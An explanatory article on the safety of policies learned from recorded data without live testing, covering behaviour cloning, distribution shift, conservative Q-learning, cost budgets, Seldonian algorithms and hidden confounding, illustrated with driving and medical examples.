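# Safety of policies learned from recorded data without live testing

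## How a policy is learned from recorded data

Offline policy learning trains a decision-making system on records of past behaviour, without letting the system act while it learns. The result is a policy, which is a rule, today usually a neural network, that chooses an action from what an agent observes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent repeatedly acts, observes the result and adjusts its policy. Offline methods instead use a log, a fixed dataset of recorded observations, actions and outcomes. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compare the ambition of offline learning with image and speech recognition, where larger datasets have produced better systems. Offline learning is difficult because a log records only what followed from the actions somebody took, while a useful new policy will sometimes take different ones.

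### A driving log and its notation

For example, a car's computer might record the state and action ten times a second while a person drives around a town. The state $s_t$ consists of the camera image and the speed, and the action $a_t$ is the driver's use of the wheel and pedals. The next reading, taken after the car and other road users have moved, gives $s_{t+1}$. Engineers assign each step a reward $r_t = r(s_t, a_t)$, such as the distance covered along the route. Together, $(s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1})$ form one transition, and a whole trip forms a trajectory $\tau$.

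The behaviour policy is the policy that chose the recorded actions, in this case the driver's. It gives the probability $\pi_\beta(a \mid s)$ of action $a$ in state $s$. In a log from a large fleet, it is a mixture of many drivers' policies, and an analyst can only estimate it from how often each action follows each kind of state.

The standard model of such a process is the Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states and actions, a distribution $d_0$ over first states, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A policy $\pi$ that runs for $H$ steps earns on average

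$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

The average is over the trajectories that $\pi$ would produce, but the log contains trajectories from $\pi_\beta$. The model also assumes that the state contains everything relevant. A camera image does not, because it leaves out things hidden from view, such as a child behind a parked van. A partially observed version of the model covers this case, but most of the guarantees below assume that the full state is observed.

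Reward alone is a poor place to record harm, because a policy could then buy a collision with enough saved minutes. A constrained decision process keeps the two apart. It adds a cost function $c(s,a)$, say 1 for a step with a collision and 0 for any other, and defines the expected cost of an episode as

$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t} c(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

The task is then to maximise $J(\pi)$ subject to $J_c(\pi) \le b$. The number $b$ is the cost budget, the largest expected amount of harm per episode that still counts as safe. With $b = 0.001$ the car may cause one collision per thousand trips on average. (Some versions discount the cost as they do the reward; without the discount, $b$ reads directly as harm per trip.)

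### Behaviour cloning

The simpler form of standard offline training ignores rewards and costs and copies the driver. Behaviour cloning treats each recorded state as a question and the recorded action as its answer. For $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps, its most basic loss is the share of steps on which policy and driver disagree:

$$\hat{L}(\pi) = \frac{1}{nH}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\{\pi(s_t^i) \neq a_t^i\}.$$

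Training a neural network requires a smoother loss. For discrete actions, the usual choice is the logarithmic loss, the sum of $-\log \pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)$ over all steps, which grows as the policy gives the recorded action less probability. For steering angles, squared error serves the same purpose.

Neither loss measures harm, so a policy that exactly reproduces a driver who speeds past schools gets a perfect score. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) likewise measures a clone by how far it falls short of its expert, without assuming that the expert is any good. Cloning can therefore keep $J_c$ within budget only if the behaviour policy did so and the copy stays close to it.

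### Distribution shift

A clone with a low training loss can still have difficulty staying close to the driver's behaviour. The driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so the log has almost no pictures taken from the verge. Suppose the clone steers slightly wrong and drifts half a metre. Its camera now records a view that is rare in the log, so its next action is more likely to be wrong, and the view after that is even less like those in the log. Distribution shift is this difference between the states a policy meets when it acts and the states in its training data.

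*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse a clone can do than the expert. If the clone disagrees with the expert with probability $\epsilon$ on the states the expert visits, and no step has a cost above 1, then the clone's total cost over $H$ steps exceeds the expert's by at most $H^2\epsilon$. The bound grows with the square of $H$ because the clone has a chance of about $\epsilon$ of leaving familiar states at each step, and may then go wrong on every remaining step. For a one-minute trip at ten decisions a second, $H$ is 600. An error rate of one in 10,000 would give 0.06 mistakes per trip if mistakes stayed isolated, but the bound allows 36. In some problems a clone does this badly, so no better bound holds for all cases.

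The same researchers proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). It runs the current policy, records the states that the policy reaches, asks the expert what to do in them, adds the answers to the dataset and retrains. The excess cost then falls to about $uH\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide, empty road $u$ is small, but it can be as large as $H$ when an error is irrecoverable, and the advantage then disappears. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method against compounding errors. DAgger is not an offline method, because it needs an available expert and runs the policy before anyone has shown it to be safe.

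Theoretical results on whether the quadratic growth is inevitable differ largely because their assumptions differ. According to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case, even if it can query a deterministic expert during training. Foster and colleagues find that cloning with the logarithmic loss falls short of the expert by an amount that grows only linearly with $H$ if the expert is deterministic, the policy class contains the expert's exact rule, and the policy applies one rule at every time step. If the total reward of an episode also has a fixed limit, the shortfall does not grow with $H$. The quadratic term returns if each time step has a separate rule. As predicted, longer episodes did not widen the gap between clone and expert in Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game.

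Those experts were trained networks. A human driver looks in mirrors that the camera does not show, so the policy class does not contain the driver's true rule. The driver also brakes a little differently each day, and Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic dependence is unavoidable in general for experts who act partly at random. Their work gives good reason to prefer the logarithmic loss, but only weak reason to expect that small errors will not grow on a real road.

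### Offline reinforcement learning and the unseen action

Offline reinforcement learning, the other form of standard training, uses the rewards and tries to do better than the driver. Its central object is the Q-function: $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total discounted reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. Q-learning fits a network $Q_\theta$ to the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\bar\theta}(s', a'),$$

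where $\bar\theta$ is an older copy of the network's weights. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available next.

Choosing the action with the highest estimated value causes trouble when the log has no examples of some actions. At some recorded moment on a fast road, for example, the log may contain many examples of braking and of holding speed, but none of swerving onto the verge. The network still estimates a value for swerving by extrapolating from other actions and states, and no recorded outcome corrects it. If that value is too high, the maximum selects it. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the error then passes backwards, inflating the targets for earlier states. An agent that practises would try the swerve, get a bad result and lower its estimate, but an offline learner cannot try it. According to *Safe Deployment of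 Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025), the familiar stabilisers of online learning (paired Q-networks, slowly updated targets, more data) reduce the inflation only slightly.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured this inflation by comparing the value each method predicted for its own policy with the return the policy earned in simulation. On one dataset from a one-legged hopping robot, a method that took the lower of two Q-estimates overestimated the return by 26 trillion. With twenty estimates, it still overestimated by 885,000. The resulting policies can be useless. On data from an expert hopper, soft actor-critic, an algorithm built for online practice, scored 0.7 on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level, while plain behaviour cloning scored 109. On data from a simulated runner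 acting randomly, soft actor-critic did better, scoring 30.5 to cloning's 2.1, because the data contained no good behaviour to copy. Ordinary Q-learning can also work offline. Levine and colleagues cite a robot that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts, though live practice afterwards still improved it considerably.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method that Kumar and colleagues propose, is the usual baseline of this kind. It minimises

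$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\Big[\log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \hat\pi_\beta}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big] \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s') \sim D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big],$$

where $D$ is the log and $\hat\pi_\beta$ the behaviour policy as estimated from it.

- The squared term on the right is ordinary Q-learning: it pulls each estimate towards its target $y$.
- The log-sum-exp term is a smooth version of the maximum over actions. Minimising it pushes down whichever actions currently have the highest values, recorded or not.
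- The subtracted term pushes the values of recorded actions back up.
- The weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly the penalty counts against the fit to the rewards.

The derivative of the penalty with respect to $Q(s,a)$ is $\alpha\left(e^{Q(s,a)}/\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')} - \hat\pi_\beta(a \mid s)\right)$. For a swerve that never appears in the log, the second term is zero, so the penalty always pushes its value down. For common actions, the two terms roughly cancel. This deliberate underestimation of actions that the log covers poorly is called pessimism. On the hopper dataset above, CQL's prediction was 7.48 below the true return.

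Kumar and colleagues prove that, if $\alpha$ is large enough and the policy changes slowly during training, the predicted value of the policy does not exceed its true value at the states in the log. This guarantee concerns an average over the policy's actions, so the estimate for a single action may still be too high. The proof covers tables, linear functions and some neural networks, but not deep networks in general. A CQL policy can still drift into unfamiliar states once it acts. The objective also leaves out the cost $c$, so a cautious estimate of the reward $J$ does not show that the policy meets the budget $J_c \le b$. Other training methods add the budget, or tie the policy to a trusted baseline.

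It is also hard to know when to stop training. Levine and colleagues reproduce learning curves for a simulated running robot in which the return rises and then collapses during training, and a larger dataset does not generally prevent the collapse. Researchers detected the collapse in these experiments by running the policy. In supervised learning, they could monitor the error on held-out data and stop in time. Kumar and colleagues list finding an equivalent for offline reinforcement learning as an open problem.

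### Four kinds of test

The easiest check uses held-out recorded data. Developers set some trips aside and compare the policy's predictions with what the driver did. This is called open-loop evaluation because the predicted steering never moves the car. It can rank a worse policy above a better one. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) reproduces a comparison of two cloned driving policies in a realistic video game, only one of which received the car's recent path as an input. That policy predicted held-out actions better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). When it drove, it covered about half the distance the other did and had 6.49 collisions against 3.38, though results varied widely between runs. The paper attributes such reversals to causal confusion, a policy's reliance on something that merely accompanies the right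 action. *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Gupta, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) likewise warns that confused policies can do well on open-loop measures and fail catastrophically in use.

In a simulator, the policy's actions determine what it observes next, so compounding errors can appear. In an expert query, a person says what they would do in a given situation. In a live rollout, the policy drives the real car.

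These tests also differ in whether they are interventions, which set a variable from outside instead of only observing it. The notation $do(X = x)$ means that someone forces the variable $X$ to the value $x$, so its usual causes no longer affect it. So $p(A \mid X = x)$ describes the driver's action $A$ on occasions when $X$ happened to equal $x$, and $p(A \mid do(X = x))$ describes it when someone has made $X$ equal $x$. For example, if a dashboard light comes on with the brakes, the log will show that the driver is almost always braking when the light is on, but switching the light on by hand would not make the driver brake.

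A live rollout is an intervention because the policy acts in place of the driver. An expert query is also an intervention because it sets what the expert sees and records the response. A simulator run intervenes on a model of the world, so its results apply to the road only as far as the model is accurate. Scoring held-out data is not an intervention, however much data there is.

DAgger and the query method of de Haan and colleagues both run the learned policy to find the states to ask an expert about, which requires a simulator or a live trial. De Haan and colleagues also offer an alternative for cases where only recorded demonstrations exist, but it has the same requirement because it runs candidate policies and compares the rewards they collect. Asking an expert about a stored or edited camera image requires neither a simulator nor a live trial.

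Live testing may be ruled out because the first people at risk are often outsiders, such as patients or pedestrians. Levine and colleagues write that in medicine, clinicians would find it hard to deploy even a fully trained policy, and nobody would deploy a half-trained one. An injury or the effects of a wrong treatment may be permanent, whereas a simulator can be restarted after a crash. Live testing is also expensive, because robots need supervision and dialogue systems need people to talk to. Rare harms add to the expense because detecting them takes many trials. If a car has a collision on one trip in a hundred, ten times the limit in the earlier example, and trips are independent, it still has more than a one-in-three chance of completing 100 test trips without a collision.

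## What "safe" can mean before a policy has been run

Researchers use "safe" for at least five different claims about a policy learned from a log. They may call a driving policy safe because its expected harm stays within a set limit, because it probably does no worse than the drivers it replaces, or because it keeps to situations and manoeuvres that appear in the log. They may also call it safe because it brakes in response to the right cues, or because somebody has checked the data it learned from. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true of a policy when another is false.

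### Five claims

In the table below, $\pi_D$ is the policy that an algorithm returns after training on the log $D$, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. In an observation, $x$ stands for the causes of the right action, such as a pedestrian in the road, and $z$ for everything else, such as a dashboard light. The rule $\pi^*$ maps $x$ to the right action. Developers select a set $S$ of trajectories for training, and $U(S)$ is the share of these whose cost exceeds the budget $b$.

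| Claim | Formula | Assumptions | Evidence without a rollout | Refuting observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within budget | $J_c(\pi) \le b$ | The cost function records the harm that matters; conditions stay as they were in the log | An estimate of $J_c(\pi)$ from the log, with an upper confidence limit below $b$ | An average cost clearly above $b$ over many rollouts |
| No worse than before | $\Pr_D[J_c(\pi_D) \le J_c(\pi_\beta)] \ge 1-\delta$ | Independent trajectories; known probabilities for the recorded actions; overlap; unchanged conditions | A confidence limit on the difference in cost, from data that training did not use | Worse policies from more than a share $\delta$ of many fresh logs |
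| Coverage | $\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \Rightarrow \pi_\beta(a \mid s) > 0$ | A good estimate of $\pi_\beta$; the same starting states and transitions | A comparison of the policy's actions with the recorded ones, state by state | One action that the behaviour policy would never take in that state |
| Right causes | $\pi(a \mid x, z) = \pi^*(a \mid x)$ for every $z$ | Somebody can separate $x$ from $z$; the policy observes $x$ | Edited observations in which only $z$ changes; an expert's answers about the right action | An action that changes when only $z$ changes |
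| Clean training data | $\Pr[U(S) \le \alpha] \ge 1-\delta$ | Correct labels; a random sample of labelled trajectories | The labels on that sample | An unsafe share above $\alpha$ in more than a share $\delta$ of repeated samplings |

The claims about budget, coverage and causes describe one finished policy, while the no-worse claim describes the algorithm that produced it. In *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Berducci and Grosu (2022) make this distinction, calling an algorithm safe if, with high probability, it does not return a policy that performs below a given threshold. The probability is over the logs that could have been recorded, since the algorithm might have returned a different policy if the same drivers had made different trips. With $\delta = 0.05$, up to five in a hundred such logs may lead to a worse policy, and that policy may be worse on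 every trip. If a released policy turns out worse, its developers cannot tell from this alone whether it is one of the failures the guarantee allows or whether an assumption was false.

"No worse" also depends on what developers measure. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak et al., 2020) describes systems at Adobe that choose advertisements. The rule there is never to deploy a policy with a lower lifetime value (clicks per visitor over all visits) than the previous one. This is the reward form of the claim, $J(\pi_D) \ge J(\pi_\beta)$. It protects the business from losing clicks, but a policy could satisfy it and still do more harm than the previous one in ways that clicks do not record.

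*High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (Chandak, Shankar and Thomas, 2021) applies the coverage condition to whole trajectories, requiring that the behaviour policy be able to produce every trajectory the new policy can produce. The table's condition on single actions is enough to guarantee this, because both policies start from the same states and face the same transitions. If the new policy takes only actions the behaviour policy might take, it can reach only states the behaviour policy might reach. But a possible trajectory may not appear in a finite log. If the driver takes the new policy's preferred action half the time, a particular sequence of 20 such actions has a chance of about one in a million. In practice, developers therefore need the behaviour policy to take the new policy's actions reasonably often, not just with some nonzero probability.

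Developers can test the claim about causes without driving the car. To check whether a policy relies on the dashboard light that comes on with the brakes, an engineer can edit a stored image of an empty road so that the light is on, then run the network on it. If the policy now brakes, the claim is false. If it does not, the test rules out reliance on the light, but not on other correlates that the engineer did not edit. A policy that never brakes would also ignore the light, which is why the formula compares the policy's action with the correct action.

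### Policies that meet one claim and fail another

A policy that is no worse than an unsafe predecessor can still be unsafe. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) trained policies for fifteen simulated locomotion and navigation tasks with cost budgets of 20 or 25. For a four-legged robot called Ant, a policy cloned from the whole log had an average cost of 175 against a budget of 20. If the behaviour policy had about the same cost as its clone, a new policy with a cost of 100 would be a large improvement but still have five times the budgeted cost. For Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the clone of the whole log had a cost of 10, so under the same assumption a new policy with a cost of 18 would be within the budget of 20 but worse than the one it replaced.

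The Ant clone also shows that coverage alone gives little protection when the log is full of violations. A policy that acts on the right causes may still lack coverage. For example, it might brake correctly for a pedestrian in snow even though every trip in the log took place in summer. The log would contain no evidence of this, so the developers would have to rely on the claim that the policy acts on the right causes. Conversely, a policy that brakes in response to the dashboard light acts on the wrong cause, but it may stay within budget and coverage for years, until a mechanic disconnects the light.

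Clean training data can also produce an unsafe policy. Haroon and Fleming cloned only trajectories whose cost was within budget, yet on three of twenty tasks (the fifteen above and five more) the resulting policy exceeded the budget. They attribute this to the yes-or-no label, which admits trajectories right up to the limit and so leaves the clone no margin, and to errors that cloning itself adds. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, another training set they selected was 14.5% unsafe, below their target of 25%, but the policy cloned from it had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. That average is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 62 over five training runs.

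Policies can also stay within budget after training on data that fail the test. Haroon and Fleming's procedure certified the training data on only four of the fifteen tasks, but its policies met the budget on twelve. When the budget is 25, an episode with a cost of 26 counts as fully unsafe, although a policy cloned from many such episodes may need only a small improvement to meet the budget. On Ant, even the best-scoring selections were more than 25% unsafe and the procedure did not certify them, but the clone it then trained had a cost of 1.

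### Average harm and rare harm

The budget $J_c(\pi) \le b$ limits the average cost per episode. Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in 95% of episodes and 200 in the other 5%. Its expected cost is $0.05 \times 200 = 10$, well within a budget of 25, even though one episode in twenty has a cost of eight times the budget. A second policy with a cost of exactly 10 in every episode has the same expected cost. If a cost of 10 means a few brushes with the kerb and 200 means a serious crash, most passengers would prefer the second policy.

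Several other quantities distinguish these policies. The chance that an episode exceeds the budget is 5% for the uneven policy and zero for the steady one. The average cost of the worst 5% of episodes, known as the conditional value at risk, is 200 for the uneven policy and 10 for the steady one. The variance in cost is $0.05 \times 200^2 - 10^2 = 1900$ for the uneven policy, compared with zero for the steady one.

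Chandak and colleagues argue that a guarantee on the mean may not be enough where much money or public well-being is at stake, and they show how to estimate the variance from a log. They give each recorded trajectory a weight $\rho$, the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the behaviour policy. If $G$ is the trajectory's total reward or cost, the average of $\rho G$ over the log estimates the new policy's mean. The spread of $\rho G$, however, does not estimate the spread of $G$. For example, if every trip costs exactly 10, the true variance is zero. With weights of 0.5 on half the trips and 1.5 on the rest, the weighted costs are 5 and 15, and their variance is 25. Chandak and colleagues instead use

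$$\mathrm{Var}_\pi(G) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[\rho G^2] - \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[\rho G]\big)^2.$$

The method estimates the squared term by multiplying averages from two separate halves of the log, because squaring a single average would bias the result. It requires coverage and the probabilities of the recorded actions. The uncertainty of the estimate can grow exponentially with trajectory length.

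Variance is a loose guide to rare harm, even when developers know it exactly. By Cantelli's inequality, a cost with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ exceeds $\mu$ by $t$ or more with probability at most $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + t^2)$. The uneven policy has a 5% chance of reaching 200 and the same chance of exceeding 25. The bound is 5% for the first but 89% for the second.

A simpler remedy is to give an episode a cost of 1 if something unacceptable happens and 0 otherwise, so that its expected cost is the probability of that event. Berducci and Grosu use this kind of cost for violations of a safety requirement and end the episode at the first violation, so users only have to recognise a violation and choose an acceptable (discounted) probability. However, a scratch and a fatal crash may count the same, so developers may also want to limit the average severity.

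A policy can meet its budget on average and still exceed it in many episodes. Haroon and Fleming ran policies whose averages met the budget on twelve of fifteen tasks, and put the chance of an over-budget episode at 0.224, compared with 0.627 for policies cloned from the whole logs. These figures pool all fifteen tasks, including the three where the average was too high. Even so, a reader who knew only that most averages were acceptable would probably not expect more than one episode in five to exceed the limit.

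### The Seldonian framework

A standard learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest score. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), propose that designers should instead look for an algorithm that a user can hold to a limit on harm. The user supplies a measure $g$, which is positive when a policy's behaviour is unacceptable, and a probability $\delta$. The designer must provide an algorithm $a$ that satisfies

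$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

and performs as well as possible within that limit. Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Setting $g(\pi) = J_c(\pi) - J_c(\pi_\beta)$ gives the no-worse claim, and $g(\pi) = J_c(\pi) - b$ gives a high-probability version of the budget claim.

A user can specify harmful outcomes without knowing which network weights would cause them. *AI Safety*, a UMass Amherst web page about the project, gives the example of a medical researcher who marks records in which blood sugar fell dangerously low. The algorithm then has to work out which policies would make such records more frequent. The guarantee is probabilistic because no finite log could provide certainty, and an algorithm that required certainty would never change anything.

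A common alternative is to subtract $\lambda$ times the harm from the policy's score. Thomas and colleagues object that a user has no obvious way to choose $\lambda$. In their example, an algorithm predicts the aptitude of job applicants, and the user wants the average error for two groups to differ by at most 0.1. The right value of $\lambda$ was about 4.9, but they could find it only because they had invented the population and could generate as much data as they liked. A user can understand a limit of 0.1 without that analysis. A penalty can also fail on a small dataset when a harmful solution happens to look harmless.

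The Seldonian algorithms that Thomas and colleagues describe guard against such accidents by using one part of the data to choose a single candidate and the rest to test it. One of their regression algorithms uses 20% of the data for the choice and 80% for the test. The algorithm returns the candidate only if an upper confidence limit on $g$ is at or below zero, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found". Testing a single candidate matters because if an algorithm tested 100 unsafe candidates, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass more than 99% of the time.

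Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The policy chose how much insulin to inject before a meal, and the constraint forbade any increase in low blood sugar compared with the initial treatment. A standard algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never returned such a policy in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. This is good evidence that a separate test catches failures that a penalty misses, but it comes from one metabolic simulator, and the researchers do not offer either algorithm for clinical use.

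The strength of the guarantee depends on how the confidence limit is calculated. Hoeffding's inequality works for any outcome between 0 and 1 and adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2m}$ to the average of $m$ independent observations. Even if developers had 1,000 collision-free trips that directly represented the new policy, the upper limit on its collision rate would be 3.9% with $\delta = 0.05$. To certify a rate of at most one collision per thousand trips, they would need about 1.5 million collision-free trips. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes needs only about 3,000, but that is still a lot for many projects.

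Researchers often use approximate limits because they require less data. Thomas and colleagues call the resulting algorithms quasi-Seldonian, and Theocharous and colleagues call them "semi-safe". When Theocharous and colleagues simulated lower limits on reward with heavy-tailed data, a strict inequality produced no errors, although 5% were allowed, while an approximate method based on resampling stayed close to 5%. For rare harms, an approximate upper limit can be too low. Student's t-test, one of the approximate methods, estimates uncertainty from the variation in the sample, so if there are no collisions in 1,000 trips, its upper limit on the collision rate is zero. If one collision per thousand trips is permitted, a policy with twice that rate would have a 13.5% chance of producing such a sample and passing the test.

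### When the algorithm finds no solution

An algorithm may return no solution because it has too little data or because the user has asked for something impossible. In the job applicant example, no prediction rule can give both groups nearly equal average predictions and nearly equal average errors, because the groups' true aptitudes differ. A standard algorithm would return a rule anyway, and the user might never learn that the rule broke one of the conditions.

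One objection to refusal is that it leaves existing practice in place. A hospital still has to choose a dose, and if its current rule is bad, patients continue to suffer from it. Thomas and colleagues partly agree. They say refusal suits cases where the algorithm is meant to improve a working rule, and that their framework may not be viable where somebody must make a new decision. But they argue that having too little data does not oblige anyone to use a method without guarantees. Developers can collect more data or accept a weaker, openly stated guarantee.

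The reply is convincing for the no-worse claim, because keeping the old policy cannot make things worse, but it is weaker for the budget claim. The framework counts "No Solution Found" as acceptable by definition, setting $g \le 0$ for it, even though the old policy may still exceed the budget. If the human drivers already have more than one collision per thousand trips, a refusal leaves that rate unchanged, and their employer has to look for another remedy.

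Counting refusals as successes also affects the meaning of $\delta$. An algorithm that always refuses satisfies every constraint, and one that refuses 99 times in 100 could satisfy $\delta = 0.05$ even if every policy it returned were unsafe. Haroon and Fleming found this pattern when they repeatedly drew samples to certify training data for Ant. Every certificate their procedure issued was wrong, but it issued one in fewer than 1% of draws, so its error rate stayed well within the permitted 10%. They therefore recommend reporting how often the procedure certifies. Dividing $\delta$ by that rate gives an upper limit on the chance that a given certificate is wrong. With $\delta = 0.1$, the limit is 12.5% if the procedure certifies in 80% of draws, but if it certifies in only 1%, the limit exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

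## What recorded data can and cannot show about an untested policy

A confidence limit accounts for the possibility that a log is too small. It does not account for information that would still be missing if more records of the same kind were added, such as the reasons for the recorded actions. Without that information, two situations can produce exactly the same log even though a new policy would be safe in one and dangerous in the other.

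### One log, two worlds

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients. A doctor gave 500 of them a drug (action 1), and 50 of these (10%) came to harm. The other 500 received the standard treatment (action 0), and 150 of them (30%) came to harm. A developer proposes a policy that gives everyone the drug and wants to know how many patients it would harm.

In world A, the doctor tosses a coin to choose each patient's treatment. The patients who get the drug are typical of all patients, so giving it to everyone would harm 10%. In world B, half the patients are frail, which the doctor notices but does not write down. Robust patients always get the drug, and it harms 10% of them. Frail patients always get the standard treatment, which harms 30% of them, but the drug would harm 90% of them. Giving everyone the drug would harm $0.5 \times 10\% + 0.5 \times 90\% = 50\%$.

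| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the drug | A random half | The robust half |
| Recorded harm with the drug | 10% | 10% |
| Recorded harm with the standard treatment | 30% | 30% |
| Harm the drug would do to patients who got the standard treatment | 10% | 90% |
| Harm if everyone gets the drug | 10% | 50% |

No analysis of the log can distinguish the two worlds, because every recorded frequency is the same in both. A million records would give more precise estimates of the 10% and the 30%, but would not show which world is the real one. At present 20% of all patients come to harm, and the new policy would either lower that rate to 10% or raise it to 50%.

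The log does set some limits. Let $Y = 1$ mean that a patient comes to harm. The policy changes nothing for patients who got the drug anyway, so their recorded outcomes still hold. Let $q$ be the share of the other patients whom the drug would have harmed. Then

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(A=1)) = 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times q = 0.05 + 0.5q.$$

Nobody gave these patients the drug, so the log contains no information about $q$, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The harm could therefore be anything from 5% to 55%. World A has $q = 0.1$ and world B has $q = 0.9$. The range is 50 percentage points wide because the policy would change the treatment of 50% of patients.

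The range also contains the present harm rate of 20%, which corresponds to $q = 0.3$. The range contains the present rate for any log and any new policy, because the changed actions might have done exactly as much harm as the recorded ones. So without further assumptions, a log can never show that a new policy is safer than the old one. It can show that a policy stays within a budget if the budget is generous or the policy changes very little. For example, a policy that changes the treatment of only 1% of patients cannot move the harm rate by more than one percentage point.

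### Overlap and hidden confounders

Two conditions together make the answer recoverable. One is overlap, the coverage condition from the previous section, which here requires that some patients of every recorded kind got the drug. The other is that there is no hidden confounder, an unrecorded cause that influenced both the action and its outcome. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of socioeconomic status in medical data, which can affect both the treatment people get and how well they recover. If both conditions hold, then

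$$P(Y=1 \mid do(A=a)) = \sum_s P(s)\, P(Y=1 \mid A=a, S=s),$$

where $s$ stands for everything the log records about a patient before treatment. Without a hidden confounder, patients in the same recorded state who got different treatments are comparable. With overlap, each state has a recorded harm rate to put into the sum.

In world B, frailty is a hidden confounder. If the doctor had recorded it, it would no longer be hidden, but overlap would fail because no frail patient ever got the drug. The range would still be 5% to 55%. More detailed records often make hidden confounding less likely but also divide the log into narrower groups, some of which contain only one action.

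Developers can check overlap by counting the actions in each recorded state, but these counts don't reveal hidden confounders, since they are the same in worlds A and B. To rule out hidden confounders, developers have to know how the actions were chosen. If a neural network chose them and its only input was the stored state, there can be no hidden cause of the action. Many simulated datasets come from such networks, so good results on them are little evidence that a method will work on logs of human drivers or doctors.

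Both conditions are harder to meet over many steps. Suppose a driver and a new policy agree on 99% of decisions, independently at each step. Over a one-minute trip with 600 decisions, they agree throughout with probability $0.99^{600}$, or about 0.24%. In a log of 10,000 trips, they would agree from start to finish on about 24. On the rest, the policy would have departed from the record at some point, so without assumptions about what would have happened next, its collision risk could be almost anything from 0 to 100%.

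If the recorded state contains everything relevant, developers can learn more from the log by combining steps from different trips, and they need overlap only in each state the new policy reaches. But distribution shift may lead the policy to states that are rare in the log, and combining steps is invalid if the recorded state leaves out a relevant cause.

*Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (Jing and Nakahira, 2025) gives an example of how large the error can be. A hidden condition is good or bad with equal probability at each step. Action 1 is always safe when the condition is good, but has only a 10% chance of being safe when it is bad. The behaviour policy can see the condition. It takes action 1 half the time when the condition is good and never when it is bad, so every use of action 1 in the log is safe. A policy that cannot see the condition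 and takes action 1 has a 55% chance of staying safe for one step. Its chance of staying safe for ten steps of action 1 is $0.55^{10}$, or about 0.25%, while an estimate taken directly from the log would be 100%.

A hidden cause that lasts for a whole episode can also lead a policy to treat its own past actions as evidence about that cause. Suppose the doctor in world B sees each patient several times. In the log, a patient who got the drug once always gets it again, because that patient is robust. A clone that can see past treatments will learn to repeat them. If it happens to give a frail patient the drug on the first visit, it will keep giving it, even though its own first choice is no evidence that the patient is robust. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) lists such "causal delusions" among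 the known reasons why imitation fails.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The problem in the two worlds is a general one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers questions such as how often patients who got the drug came to harm. Doing covers questions such as how many patients would come to harm if everyone got it. Imagining covers questions such as whether a particular patient who died without the drug would have lived with it.

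Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that data from one level almost always leave some questions at the higher levels unanswered. "Almost always" is a technical term here. The sets of causal mechanisms for which observation would answer every question about interventions are a negligible part of all possible sets, as a single point is of a line. More data of the same kind or more computing power does not change this.

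The chapter illustrates the gap with an invented medical example. The survival rate is 43 percentage points higher for treated patients than for untreated ones. Yet only 25% of patients would survive if doctors treated everyone, compared with 40% if they treated nobody. The doctors choose well whom to treat, since about 90% of the patients who survived untreated would have died with the treatment. A policy that treats everyone would not use the judgement that made the treatment look good.

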